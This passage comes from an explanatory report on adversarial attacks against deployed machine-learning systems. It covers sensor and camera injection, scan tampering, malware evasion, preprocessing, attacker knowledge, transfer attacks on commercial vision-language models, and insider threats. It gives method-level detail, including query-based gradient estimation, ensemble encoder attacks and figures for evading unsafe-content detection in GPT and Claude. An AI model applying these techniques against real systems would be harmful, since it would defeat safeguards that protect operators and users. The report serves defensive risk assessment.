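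The tools have also become more convenient. ID Tech Wire (2026) summarises an investigation by Cybernews researchers into an Android toolkit that can feed an app saved photographs, recorded video or a remotely controlled stream. It needs a "rooted" phone, on which the user has taken full control of the operating system. The toolkit can also fake the phone's hardware signature, location and security profile, so a server's check on whether the phone is trustworthy may return a false result. Checks designed to spot masks and printed photographs don't address the problem, because nothing false appears in front of the camera. However, the researchers found no evidence that criminals were using the toolkit widely against real services.

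SecurityBrief describes another camera-injection case, which was added to ATLAS in December 2025. Open-source face-swapping tools and publicly accessible pictures were enough to carry out the attack on mobile identity checks. The case was an exercise by the red team of iProov, a company that sells identity checks, rather than a crime, so it provides little evidence of how often attackers succeed against other companies' products. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore shows that the method is available, but not how often it is used.

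Camera injection could also deliver true adversarial examples. An attacker could film their own face and alter each frame slightly so that the matcher matched it to the victim's. The attackers in the accounts above had pictures of the victim and software that could animate them, and none are reported to have used adversarial examples.

### When the attacker must break in

In a hospital or a security control room, the organisation normally owns the sensor, the network and the model. An outsider has to break in to carry out a digital attack, but an insider may already have access.

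A CT scan typically passes from the scanner to a nearby workstation, then over the hospital's network to an archive, and from there to the radiologist's screen or a diagnostic program. In 2019 Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues published *CT-GAN*, a study of what an attacker could do on this path. With a hospital's permission, they hid a small, cheap computer between the scanner's workstation and the rest of the network. The scans were sent unencrypted, so the device could intercept them on their way to the archive.

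The team also built software to alter lung scans. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes while another learns to tell them from real examples. The software cut a small block out of the three-dimensional scan, filled it with a realistic tumour or healthy-looking tissue, and put it back. Radiologists who didn't know about the tampering misjudged the great majority of the altered scans. They still misjudged most of them after the team warned that some scans were fake. The alterations also caused a program that screened scans for lung cancer to make errors.

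The altered scans are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, despite the word "adversarial" in the network's name. A model that reports cancer in a scan with an added tumour has read the image correctly, but the image is no longer a true record of the patient. An adversarial example would still look healthy to a radiologist while the model reported cancer. Both attacks need the same write access, so *CT-GAN* is good evidence about the hospital's input path but weak evidence about the weaknesses of models. An attacker who was a clinician submitting their own images would not need to break in.

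An intruder has less time to alter surveillance video than a medical scan, which may wait in an archive for hours before anyone reads it. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each frame. An intruder on the network must decode the frame, compute the change and encode the frame again within that time, or the delay will build up. Replaying old footage of an empty corridor requires much less computing. A perturbation prepared in advance to work on many frames requires an amount between the two, but it loses some of the advantage of tailoring the change to each frame.

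An attacker can use electromagnetic interference to put glitches into a camera's images as the signal travels from the sensor to the processor, without opening the device or logging in to it. Network security doesn't cover this part of the path, but the attacker can only create coarse patterns, not control individual pixels.

For attacks that require access, the National Academies committee regards limiting that access as the first line of defence for AI components. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) describe the model as one software component connected to sensors, data storage and other parts of a larger system. Limiting access to those parts matters because an intruder who gets into any of them may be able to alter the input without touching the model.

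### When the input is a database record

Many models take records as input instead of pictures or sound. Suppose a bank's fraud detector uses 20 fields for each payment, including the amount, the time, the age of the account and the customer's average payment over the past month. Different people can write to different fields. The customer chooses the amount and the time, and can slowly change the average by making other payments. A clerk can correct the account details. A program recalculates the average every night. A database administrator can change any field directly.

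If the administrator alters the stored average but not the payments behind it, the program will restore the correct figure that night. An auditor who adds up the payments could also notice the mismatch. The map should therefore show who can edit each field, where its value comes from, and when the system next calculates it.

Small changes also add up to less in a short record. In the linear example above, the attacker's advantage over random changes was about 388 for the colour image, but it would be only √20, or about 4.5, for a record with 20 fields. To get a large effect, the attacker may have to change individual fields substantially, unless the model is very sensitive to one of them.

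A record has no obvious equivalent of a change too small to see. Raising a payment from £9,990 to £10,010 is a tiny change, but it could trigger a reporting rule at £10,000. Changing an account's country replaces one category with another, with no smaller step between them. A sensible perturbation budget has to reflect the rules and checks that apply to each field.

There is little public evidence of attacks on operational records. None of the eleven entries on the *Case Studies Page* involves someone altering a database record to fool a deployed model. This may be partly because a bank that discovers such tampering has little reason to publish it.

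### Changing features and changing real objects

Researchers may show that changing certain features of a record or program would fool a model, but the attacker still needs a real payment history or a working program that has those features. This problem matters much less for images. Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues analysed it in 2020 in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*.

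They distinguish the feature space, which contains the numbers that the model reads, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. Write z for a program and φ for the procedure that extracts its features, so that the model receives x = φ(z). An attack in the feature space looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

An attack in the problem space has to produce an actual program z′ such that

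f(φ(z′)) ≠ f(φ(z)).

For an uncompressed image, the two tasks are nearly the same, because the features are the pixel values and the attacker can save new ones. For a program, there is usually no procedure for working backwards from x + δ to z′. A scanner might count a program's sections and record the functions it uses, but those features don't determine the program. Some combinations of features may not correspond to any working program.

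Changing one feature of a program tends to change others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If x stands for the original features, δ for the intended change and η for the side effects, the altered program has features x + δ + η. For example, an attacker might copy code from a harmless app because it lowers a malware score by 3. If the code also needs a permission that raises the score by 1, the net reduction is only 2. If the permission raises the score by 4, detection becomes more likely. The attacker has to judge each available piece of code by its total effect.

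Their formulation places four constraints on the attacker:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can only make changes that their tools and access allow, such as adding code without the original source.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered object must still do what the attacker wants.
- **Plausibility.** It should not look obviously artificial to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive any cleaning or conversion before the model reads the object.

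An altered program must still run because the attack has to preserve its semantics. A password stealer that passes the scanner and then crashes is useless to a thief. Changing a few arbitrary bytes can cause such a crash, because they may be instructions or addresses that other parts of the program rely on. Skylight avoided this problem by appending strings to the end of the file. Windows loads the parts of a program that its header lists and generally ignores data after them, so the malware behaved as before while the scanner read the strings.

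Whether an altered program must still run depends on the attacker's aim. The *Case Studies Page* describes how someone made mutated copies of a ransomware program and uploaded them to a virus-sharing platform. Most of the copies would not run, yet several security companies began to classify them as that ransomware. The copies did not need to run because the attack was poisoning rather than evasion.

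Pierazzi and colleagues also tested whether their constraints would stop an attack. Using a collection of about 170,000 Android apps, they transplanted code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They placed the new code behind conditions that were never true when the app ran, so the app's behaviour stayed the same, but a scanner that examined the app without running it would still count the code. The method evaded a well-known malware classifier and a version hardened against such attacks. It produced thousands of altered apps, taking a few minutes on average for each. Having to keep the program working made the attack more complicated but not impractical.

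### What an altered image must survive

Preprocessing also affects pictures, even though their pixels are easy to change. Let z now be the data at the stage where the attacker can write, and let g be everything the system does to it before the model. The attacker needs an altered version z′ such that

f(g(z′)) ≠ y.

Rounding is the simplest example of such processing. Attack programs usually calculate with fractions, whereas ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers. If the attack raises a value from 100 to 100.4, saving the file rounds it back to 100, but an increase to 104 survives. Rounding therefore matters most for very small perturbations and for attacks that rely on exact values close to the model's decision boundary.

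Resizing can remove a perturbation or help the attacker. Suppose a website shrinks an 896 × 896 picture to 224 × 224, so that each pixel in the model's input comes from a block of 16 original pixels. If the website averages each block, adding 4 to half of the pixels in a block and subtracting 4 from the other half leaves the average unchanged, but adding 4 to all 16 raises it by 4. An attacker who knows the resizing method can calculate the perturbation at the smaller size and apply each pixel's change to all 16 pixels in the matching block.

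Some faster downscaling methods keep one pixel from each block of 16 and discard the rest. An attacker can then control the entire picture the model is given by changing only the pixels that are kept. A person looking at the full-size upload may still recognise the original under a grid of specks, while the model is given a different picture.

JPEG compression describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Suppose the step is 16 and a pattern has a strength of 32. If the attacker raises the strength to 37, compression rounds it back to 32, but if the attacker raises it to 41, compression rounds it up to 48 and makes the change larger. Compression usually uses larger steps for fine patterns than for coarse ones, which helps explain why it destroyed so many of the subtle iterative attacks that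 Kurakin and colleagues tested. An attacker can respond by using coarser patterns or by accounting for compression when calculating the change to the image.

An attacker who alters a file also has to follow the rules of its format. A picture whose header gives the wrong dimensions may not open. Medical image files commonly store whole numbers with instructions for converting them into physical measurements, so an attacker who changes the numbers has to account for the conversion. A website may decode every upload and save it again in a standard format, which discards anything hidden in unused parts of the file but keeps most of what is visible.

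An attacker who writes at a later stage faces fewer of these obstacles, but the later stages usually admit fewer people.

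## How much the attacker needs to know about the model

Write access lets an attacker change the input, but the attacker still has to work out which changes will fool the model. In the linear example, random changes of the same size barely affected the score. The attacker therefore also needs information about the model, which can come from a copy of it, a similar model to practise on, or the model's outputs on test inputs.

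An attacker who knows the model also needs access to its input. An engineer who leaves a company with a copy of the weights knows everything about the model but may no longer have that access.

### Gradients, stand-ins and queries

An attacker with a copy of the model can use the gradient methods described earlier. Each step takes one run of the model and one run of backpropagation, so a 20-step attack needs about 20 of each. This takes little computing, and the attacker's main difficulty is getting the copy.

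An attacker without a copy of the target model can train or download a substitute, called a surrogate, and craft adversarial examples that fool it. These may also fool the target, which is known as transfer. This approach requires no contact with the target beforehand, but the attacker has to find suitable training data or a suitable public model, and cannot be sure of success.

The linear example shows why a rough stand-in can be good enough. Suppose that all the weights have the same size and that the stand-in has the correct sign for a share p of them. The attacker pushes those values the right way and all the others the wrong way, so the total shift is

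(2p − 1) · ε‖w‖₁.

If p is 0.55, only slightly better than guessing, the attacker still gets a tenth of the full shift. With ε = 4/255, that is about 2.4, or 39 times the typical effect of random noise. A larger budget can make up for a poor stand-in. Raising the score from −10 to above zero would take a p of about 0.71 at ε = 4/255, but just over 0.55 at ε = 16/255.

The attacker can also learn from the target by querying it. In a score-based attack, the target returns a number, such as its confidence in each label. The attacker raises input value i by a small amount h and measures how the score s changes:

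∂s/∂xᵢ ≈ (s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x)) / h,

where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. For the colour image with 150,528 values, one full gradient would take 150,529 queries, or a little over four hours at ten queries per second. Changing blocks of 16 × 16 pixels together, separately for each colour, reduces this to 589 queries but gives a coarser pattern. Other methods try random patterns and keep the ones that help.

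A decision-based attack needs only the label. The attacker can start from a different picture that already has the wrong label and blend it towards the original until the label changes. Ten queries are enough to locate the change to about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The attacker then tries small moves around that point to estimate the direction of the boundary between the labels, and moves along it towards the original. Each answer reveals only which side of the boundary an input is on, so these attacks usually need more queries than score-based ones. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Square Attack among the score-based methods and HopSkipJumpAttack among the decision-based ones.

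Queries to the target model can cost money, and they leave a record. An attacker can also use them to improve a stand-in model, by having the target label a collection of pictures and training the stand-in on those labels. Queries don't help if the attacker never sees the target's answers.

### RAND's test of partial knowledge

Real attackers often know something about the model without having a copy. In the report describing the drone experiment, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much this partial knowledge helps. Their small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The attacker could change every pixel and applied the one-step fast gradient sign method to 10,000 pictures not used in training. An attacker without the weights had to train a stand-in model.

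| What the attacker had | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and architecture | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its architecture only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Even the least informed attacker cut accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with 65 for the attacker who had the model. Knowing only the data or only the architecture added two or three points to the least informed attacker's 55, while knowing both added eight.

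RAND advised defenders to prioritize protecting the model's parameters and training data. An attacker without the data has to collect and label a substitute. That is a better reason for the advice than the accuracy figures, which don't show that the data matter more than the architecture. RAND called the advantage from knowing such details minor in this experiment and expected it to vary from case to case.

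Even the least informed attacker knew a good deal. RAND suggested that pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that the stand-in model may have ended up very similar to the target. The team blurred the stand-in's training pictures to make the two training sets less alike, but this raised the target's accuracy under attack only from 18% to 20%. It is also unclear how far off the attacker's guess at the architecture was, because the report's main text gives the target 64 hidden layers and the stand-in 32, while a note describes the network as having three layers.

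### Why another experiment found less transfer

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) write in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that attackers with imperfect knowledge succeed 33% of the time or less in realistic settings, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. They cite *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* by Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), which Raff co-wrote.

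That study considers an attacker who cannot query the target and gets only one attempt, because a failure would alert the defender. One of its examples is a hospital model that grades pain from facial expressions. A patient seeking drugs might want to fool it, but would not know which pictures the hospital trained it on or which grades of pain it uses.

To imitate this, Richards and colleagues gave the stand-in and the target the same architecture but varied how many classes and training pictures they shared. Each model was trained on half the classes in a dataset. With CIFAR-100, for example, each model was trained on 50 classes, and the two sets might overlap only partly. The attack took up to 1,000 small steps with a limit of ε = 0.3, which is a large and visible change if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

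More overlap did not reliably help the attacker. The table gives the correlation between each kind of overlap and the attack's success. A value near 1 means success rises with overlap, and a negative value means success tends to fall as overlap increases.

| Picture collection | Shared classes | Shared training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
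| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

The team could not explain the negative values. Results also varied more between runs when the models shared few classes, so an attacker with a single attempt would struggle to predict the outcome. A modified attack reduced this uncertainty by hiding random sets of the stand-in's classes at every step and averaging the resulting changes, so that the final change did not depend on any one class. Success then rose steadily with the amount of shared data and hardly depended on the shared classes.

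The 33% and 100% figures are not a fair comparison. Richards and colleagues define success as the number of percentage points by which the target's accuracy falls, so even a perfect attack on a model that labels 73% of clean pictures correctly would score only 73%. On this measure, RAND's white-box attack scored 65% and its least informed attack 55%. Richards and colleagues describe only experiments with transfer attacks, so the 100% must come from somewhere else. They also mention a 35% success rate on Mini-ImageNet, slightly above the limit that Raff and colleagues give.

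Some of the gap between 35% and 55% is probably real. RAND's stand-in had the same ten classes as its target, while in the 35% case the two models shared only half their classes. The 1,000 steps may also have overfitted the change to the stand-in, which RAND's single step could not do. Both experiments used small research models, and neither success rate applies to transfer attacks in general.

### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

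Researchers have since measured transfer against commercial vision-language models, which take a picture with a question or instruction and answer in words. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models private, so an outsider cannot compute those models' gradients. Researchers usually use public image encoders as stand-ins for the private models. One example is CLIP, which turns a picture into a list of numbers that reflects its content.

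The attacker chooses a second picture, x_t, whose content the model should report instead. Write Eₘ for the m-th stand-in encoder and δ for the change to the original picture x. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

Σₘ cos(Eₘ(x + δ), Eₘ(x_t)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The cosine is close to 1 when an encoder represents the two pictures in nearly the same way. Using several encoders makes the change depend less on the quirks of any one. Newer attacks also match parts of the pictures and vary the cropping or lighting during the calculation. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five stand-ins and 300 steps, and ran their experiments on one high-end graphics processor.

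To measure success, they asked each commercial model to describe both the altered picture and the picture whose content the attacker wanted it to report. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and they counted a rating of at least 0.5 as a success. Nie and colleagues used almost the same test, as did Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*.

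| Source | Models attacked | ε | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16/255 | 61.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 16/255 | 75.6% |
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16/255 | 81.2% |
| Nie and colleagues | Average of ten commercial models | 16/255 | 77.1% |
| Nie and colleagues | Average of six of those models | 8/255 | 47.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Average of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash | 16/255 | 60.0% |
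| Yuan and colleagues | The same three models | 8/255 | 28.3% |
| Yuan and colleagues | The same three models | 4/255 | 4.0% |

Jia and colleagues ran these tests in August 2026 with 1,000 pairs of pictures per model. Yuan and colleagues' figures come from a pilot with 100 pairs. Both teams found that outsiders can often succeed at 16/255, the usual limit in Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 experiments. The sharp fall in success at smaller budgets fits the linear example, in which a poor stand-in needs a large ε.

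A rating of 0.5 allows for partial success, and Nie and colleagues report lower success rates when they require a closer match. Making a model give a wrong answer is also easier than making it give a chosen one. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) fooled Claude 3.5 on 67% of pictures at ε = 16/255 but got it to describe what the attacker chose on only 26%.

A low success rate may be due to a weak attack rather than a strong model. When Jia and colleagues tested two earlier methods on GPT-5.6 Sol with the same pictures and budget, each succeeded about 32% of the time, roughly half as often as the new method. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claimed more than 90% success on three OpenAI models but did far worse on Claude 3.5. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reached at most 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini at a budget of 16. Success also depends on the model. When *On Success and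 Simplicity* (2026) asked small OpenAI models whether altered pictures and captions matched, one attack succeeded about 69% of the time on the GPT-4.1 versions and 33% to 47% on the GPT-5 versions.

The stand-in can be an ordinary image classifier rather than a vision-language model. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) used a single classifier, ResNet-50, and tested 100 pictures. Its best attack made GPT-4o answer wrongly on 57% of pictures when asked a yes-or-no question about the true label, and on 75% when asked to name the main object. The figures for Claude 3.5 were 61% and 82%.

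Nie and colleagues also tested a use closer to the spammer's problem, asking models whether pictures contained specified kinds of unsafe content. The attack reduced GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. Longer reasoning was not a reliable defence. In their captioning test, the attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with high reasoning effort.

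Ordinary image processing also removes these changes less easily than it removed the iterative ones from 2016. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues, JPEG compression reduced the attack's average success rate across six commercial models from 85.5% to 80.3%. The most effective of the six cleaning methods they tried reduced it to 58.7%. Altered pictures can also work in the normal browser versions of commercial models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples in which these versions described a panda as a dog and a pizza as elephants. These examples were selected, so they don't establish a success rate.

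### Models that users already hold

An outsider may not need a substitute model if the company ships the real one to its customers, as Cylance did with its antivirus software. Many phone apps also contain complete models.

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models*, collected about 15,000 apps from five marketplaces and found 800 distinct models in 3,064 of them. A model in an app is usually stripped down to produce answers but not gradients, and its weights may be rounded to save space. The team built a tool that recovers a usable copy without the developer's help. It finds where the app calls the model, then traces the code backwards to see how the app prepares the input and forwards to see how it reads the output. It also undoes the rounding and rebuilds the model in software that can compute gradients.

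A copied model can fail without the preparation code. In one app, the model gave the right result when the tool resized pictures to 300 × 300 pixels and a wrong one at 256 × 256. Wu and colleagues rebuilt and attacked 100 models and judged 56% of them vulnerable. They chose models that used popular software, so the 56% may not hold for all 800 models. They meant their tool to help app stores test the apps they distribute, but an attacker could recover models in the same way.

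Companies can also expose this information by accident. Raff and colleagues describe a face-recognition service whose misconfigured web server left its training data and code open to anyone. An insider may already have the weights, data and preprocessing code.

### Making stolen knowledge less useful

RAND tried two ways to protect a classifier after an attacker has learned about it. One was to split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and put one into service while keeping the others as spares. If someone steals the model in service, the defender replaces it with a spare, so the thief has only a stand-in for the model now in use.

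Against an attacker who knew neither the data nor the architecture, a model trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy, while three models, each trained on a third of the data, kept only 10% to 12%. A defender who used the smaller models to have spares would lose six to eight points against such an outsider from the start. After a theft, switching to a spare would gain two to four points over the 8% that the full model kept under white-box attack. RAND concluded that spares might be worthwhile only when theft is very likely.

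Training the spare model on all the data would avoid the initial loss, but it probably wouldn't stop the thief. RAND's attacker, who trained a separate copy with the same data and architecture, still brought accuracy down to 10%. This result is also a reason to doubt Raff and colleagues' suggestion that retraining a model every quarter would make old attacks stop working. Retraining may help if the data or classes change, but a new model trained on the same pictures could have much the same weaknesses.

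The other defence shuffled the pixels into a secret order before the model processed them. RAND found that attacks became much less effective, but the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 20%, to about 53% if that means percentage points or 58% if it means a relative drop. The network RAND used detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, such as edges, and shuffling separates those pixels.

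Shuffling protects the model only while the order stays secret. Write π for the shuffle, so that the model's output is f(π(x)). Moving pixels around doesn't change the size of a perturbation, and

π(x + δ) = π(x) + π(δ).

An attacker with both the model f and the shuffle π can compute a harmful change η for the shuffled picture, then move each value back to its original place to get δ = π⁻¹(η). With f alone, the attacker knows what η should be but not which pixels of the original to change. An attacker who can write to the data after the shuffle can add η directly and doesn't need π. An attacker who can query the whole system doesn't need π either, because the system's outputs already reflect the shuffle.

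## What changes when the attacker is an insider

An outsider usually has to obtain write access and knowledge of the model separately, while an employee may already have one or both. Writers on the subject call people with either one "insiders", so it matters which the employee has.

### Two meanings of "insider"

Draper used "insider" for people who can reach the data stream and change what the model receives. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, used it for people who know or control the model. They define an insider threat as a white-box attack or other compromise from inside the organisation that provides the model's predictions. An insider may know the network's architecture, see the intermediate values it computes, and tamper with its training. In their account, an outsider can only send inputs to the service, read its predictions, and draw on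 public knowledge about neural networks.

An ordinary member of staff can be an insider under one of these definitions but not another. A camera technician who can replace video frames but has never seen the model is an insider in Draper's sense, but lacks the knowledge that Wei and colleagues have in mind. A developer who holds the weights has that knowledge but may have no access to the live data stream.

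Even Wei and colleagues' own example of an outsider is classified differently depending on the definition. In their example, a user sends a harmless input to the service. The attacker intercepts the result, submits altered versions of the input until one fools the model, and leaves the user with the wrong answer. This attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but has gained access to the exchange between the user and the service, which is close to what Draper described.

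MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) uses one heading, "AI Model Access", for both learning about a model and feeding data to it. It's better for a defender to treat these separately, because the technician can still replace frames when the weights are locked away, and protecting the video doesn't stop the developer from copying the weights. Of the published attacks that Shapira and colleagues collected, 52% were white-box, meaning they assume the full knowledge of the model that Wei and colleagues associate with insiders.

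### Who has which access

The table classifies some typical roles in an organisation with a closed system, such as a hospital scanner or the warehouse camera described earlier. The meaning of a job title varies between employers, so each organisation would have to check what each account can actually do.

| | Knows little about the model | Has the model or knows it fully |
|---|---|---|
| Can change the live input | Sensor technician; contractor who maintains the network | Data engineer who runs the preprocessing and can read the model files |
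| Cannot change the live input | Office staff with ordinary accounts | Model developer who works only on test data; contractor who helped train the model |

A stolen account starts in the same cell as its owner.

An insider can also use one kind of access to gain another. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in which someone with physical access to a computer's graphics processor extracts an entire neural network by reading the processor's unencrypted traffic. A technician who services the server as well as the camera might obtain the model this way without permission to open its file.

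A model developer can also gain access to the input signal through preprocessing. Smith and Ingram point out that a compromised software library could add noise to images or cut text short during preprocessing, and that an attacker could tamper with this step during development or in the deployed system. A developer who writes the next preprocessing update can therefore alter every later input without logging in to the live system, unless someone catches the change before release.

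If a system accepts uploads from the public, the bottom row of the table is empty. A developer at a photo-sharing site can post a picture like anyone else, so the main advantage of the job is knowledge of the model. In a closed system, write access is usually scarcer than knowledge of the model.

The risk assessment by Shapira and colleagues, described earlier, multiplies the owner's ratings of how well an attacker meets each condition for an attack. Suppose a white-box digital attack requires only write access and the weights. With invented ratings for these two conditions, an outsider might score 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the technician 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the data engineer 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The software then takes logarithms and rescales the results, so the final scores have different proportions. The technician's low score applies only to the white-box attack, because an attack that uses a stand-in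 model has different conditions and is scored separately. The paper's main worked example concerns an outsider who posts product reviews, so it doesn't show how well the scores describe employees.

Ratings for a stolen account can go out of date quickly. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which a group it calls Storm-2949 compromised selected identities, then spread through the target organisation's cloud systems, including those that ran its production applications. The group wanted to steal data, and Microsoft's report isn't about altered model inputs. But an intruder who can spread that far may end up with both kinds of access, even if the first stolen account gave neither.

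The defender should also check whether the insider can read or change the model's outputs and logs. An insider who can read the outputs can use the query attacks described earlier, even without a copy of the model. An insider who can change the outputs doesn't need an adversarial example, because they can write in the answer they want.

An insider who controls the logs can limit what an investigator finds afterwards. Suppose the administrator of the warehouse's recording server alters the video, waits for the model to process it, then restores the original and deletes the log entries for the edit. The archive then shows a burglar whom the model failed to detect, which looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

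Software agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, also belong on the list of accounts that can change the input. An agent that cleans incoming records has write access, just as a clerk would, and anyone who can steer the agent can use that access. Smith and Ingram warn that an agent connected to a database can execute commands there, and that malicious queries can lead to a breach if the agent has too much autonomy.

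### A clinician who gains from the answer

Some people have write access because their job is to supply the input. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers et al., 2019), a policy article in *Science*, examines this situation in American health care. In one example, an insurer runs a photograph of a mole through a melanoma classifier before agreeing to pay for the mole's removal. The dermatologist takes and submits the photograph at the insurer's request, and earns money if the classifier labels the mole cancerous. The dermatologist can therefore alter the picture without breaking into any system.

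In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Finlayson described the problem as one of incentives, in which the person who submits the data may have a different goal from the owner of the system that analyses it. The dermatologist is an insider in Draper's sense, at least for their own patients' pictures, but Wei and colleagues would call them an outsider because the insurer keeps the model.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, addressed whether the dermatologist could fool the classifier without having a copy of it. The team built three classifiers, modelled on leading published systems, to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. The team attacked these classifiers with 20 steps of projected gradient descent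 at ε = 0.02, which is about 5 on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale if ε assumes values from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of images the classifiers labelled correctly.

| | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Attacker had the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker had a stand-in | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

Each classifier chose between only two labels, so any wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted. Withholding the model from the attacker made almost no difference to the attack on the retina classifier, but a substantial one to the attack on the skin classifier. The attacker's stand-in model had the same architecture as the target, which probably helped. Finlayson and colleagues considered this shared architecture realistic, because nearly all the most successful published medical classifiers began as one of a few publicly available networks.

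A dishonest dermatologist could more easily send a picture of somebody else's cancer than make an adversarial example. In their 2019 article, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expected fraudsters to start with such swaps. The insurer could respond by checking that the picture came from the right patient. According to the 2018 paper, skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and with images already submitted for other people. A small perturbation leaves the identifying features in place, so the altered image passes both checks. Adversarial examples would therefore become attractive only after insurers had made swapping images difficult.

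Medical images also complicate the definition of an adversarial example, which requires a correct label y, because specialists disagree about many moles. A dermatologist who alters only images of borderline moles gets a favourable classification that no reviewer can confidently call wrong, even with the patient's original photograph.

Some manipulations involve no false data. Finlayson and colleagues note that rotating a picture to a particular angle can change a model's answer, and a dermatologist could in theory hold the camera at any angle. In their illustration of a model that scores the risk of opioid abuse, replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" changes the result from high risk to low. They also cite the Endocrine Society, a professional body, whose website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity because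 insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended billing instead for the specific conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure, so every code on the bill would still be true.

A clinician may manipulate a model's input to help a patient rather than out of greed. For example, a doctor who is sure that a patient needs a strong painkiller might choose words that get the prescription past an insurer's model. A drug company could alter scans taken after treatment so that a trial appears to succeed. The 2018 paper adds that an insurer could perturb images of mild eye disease to avoid paying for surgery. The insurer would then have an incentive to cheat and may also run part of the input path.

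There is stronger evidence that insiders have these motives than that they use adversarial examples. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and the case of a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Neither example involved fooling a model. The 2019 article found that exaggerated billing was common but that sophisticated adversarial attacks had yet to appear in health care. It left open whether regulators should act early, since early rules might address the wrong threat and slow down useful systems.

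### How an insider affects each defence

Keeping a model secret forces an attacker without access to the weights to rely on a substitute model, but it doesn't restrict an employee who can read them. The medical experiment shows that secrecy can also fail against attackers without that access. Retraining the model after someone has left with a copy may not help much, for the reasons given earlier.

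A query limit slows an attacker who has to learn from the model's answers. At 1,000 queries a day, estimating one full gradient for the colour picture in the earlier example would take about five months. An employee with a copy of the model can run a 20-step attack on their own computer and submit the finished picture without querying the live model beforehand. The limit still hinders the sensor technician, who has no copy, but the attack that changes whole blocks of pixels needs only 589 queries, which is within one day's limit.

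Firewalls and other network perimeters separate outsiders from the systems inside. An employee's connection starts inside, and a firewall may treat a thief with an employee's password the same way as the employee. The dermatologist's picture comes from outside, but the insurer's network is supposed to let it in. Draper told Federal News Network that a machine-learning program doesn't have to be online for someone to attack it, because its inputs and outputs are enough. A perimeter still reduces the number of people who can reach the input path, but it doesn't help distinguish among those who can.

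Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person can complete it alone. Suppose that 50 people can change the live data, a different 50 can read the model, and each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning dishonest in a given year. (The figure is invented.) The chance that at least one of the data staff does so is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If the attack needs someone from each group, and their decisions are independent, the chance falls to 4.9% × 4.9%, or about 0.24%. The two people would also have to find each other and cooperate.

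Such a calculation is reliable only if access to the data and access to the model are separate. If two administrators can give themselves both, they add about 0.2% and nearly double the risk. A data technician may also not need a dishonest developer if they can use a substitute model. Separating the ability to change the input from the ability to approve or check the change is therefore more useful, because every digital attack has to change the input but not every one needs the model's weights.

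Cryptographic keys can enforce part of this separation. A scanner can sign each scan with a secret key, and the model's computer can check that the scan still matches its signature. Even an administrator who controls the whole archive cannot make a valid signature for an edited scan, because the key is in the scanner. This protection fails if the administrator can get the scanner to sign the edited version, switch off the check, or alter the data after the check.

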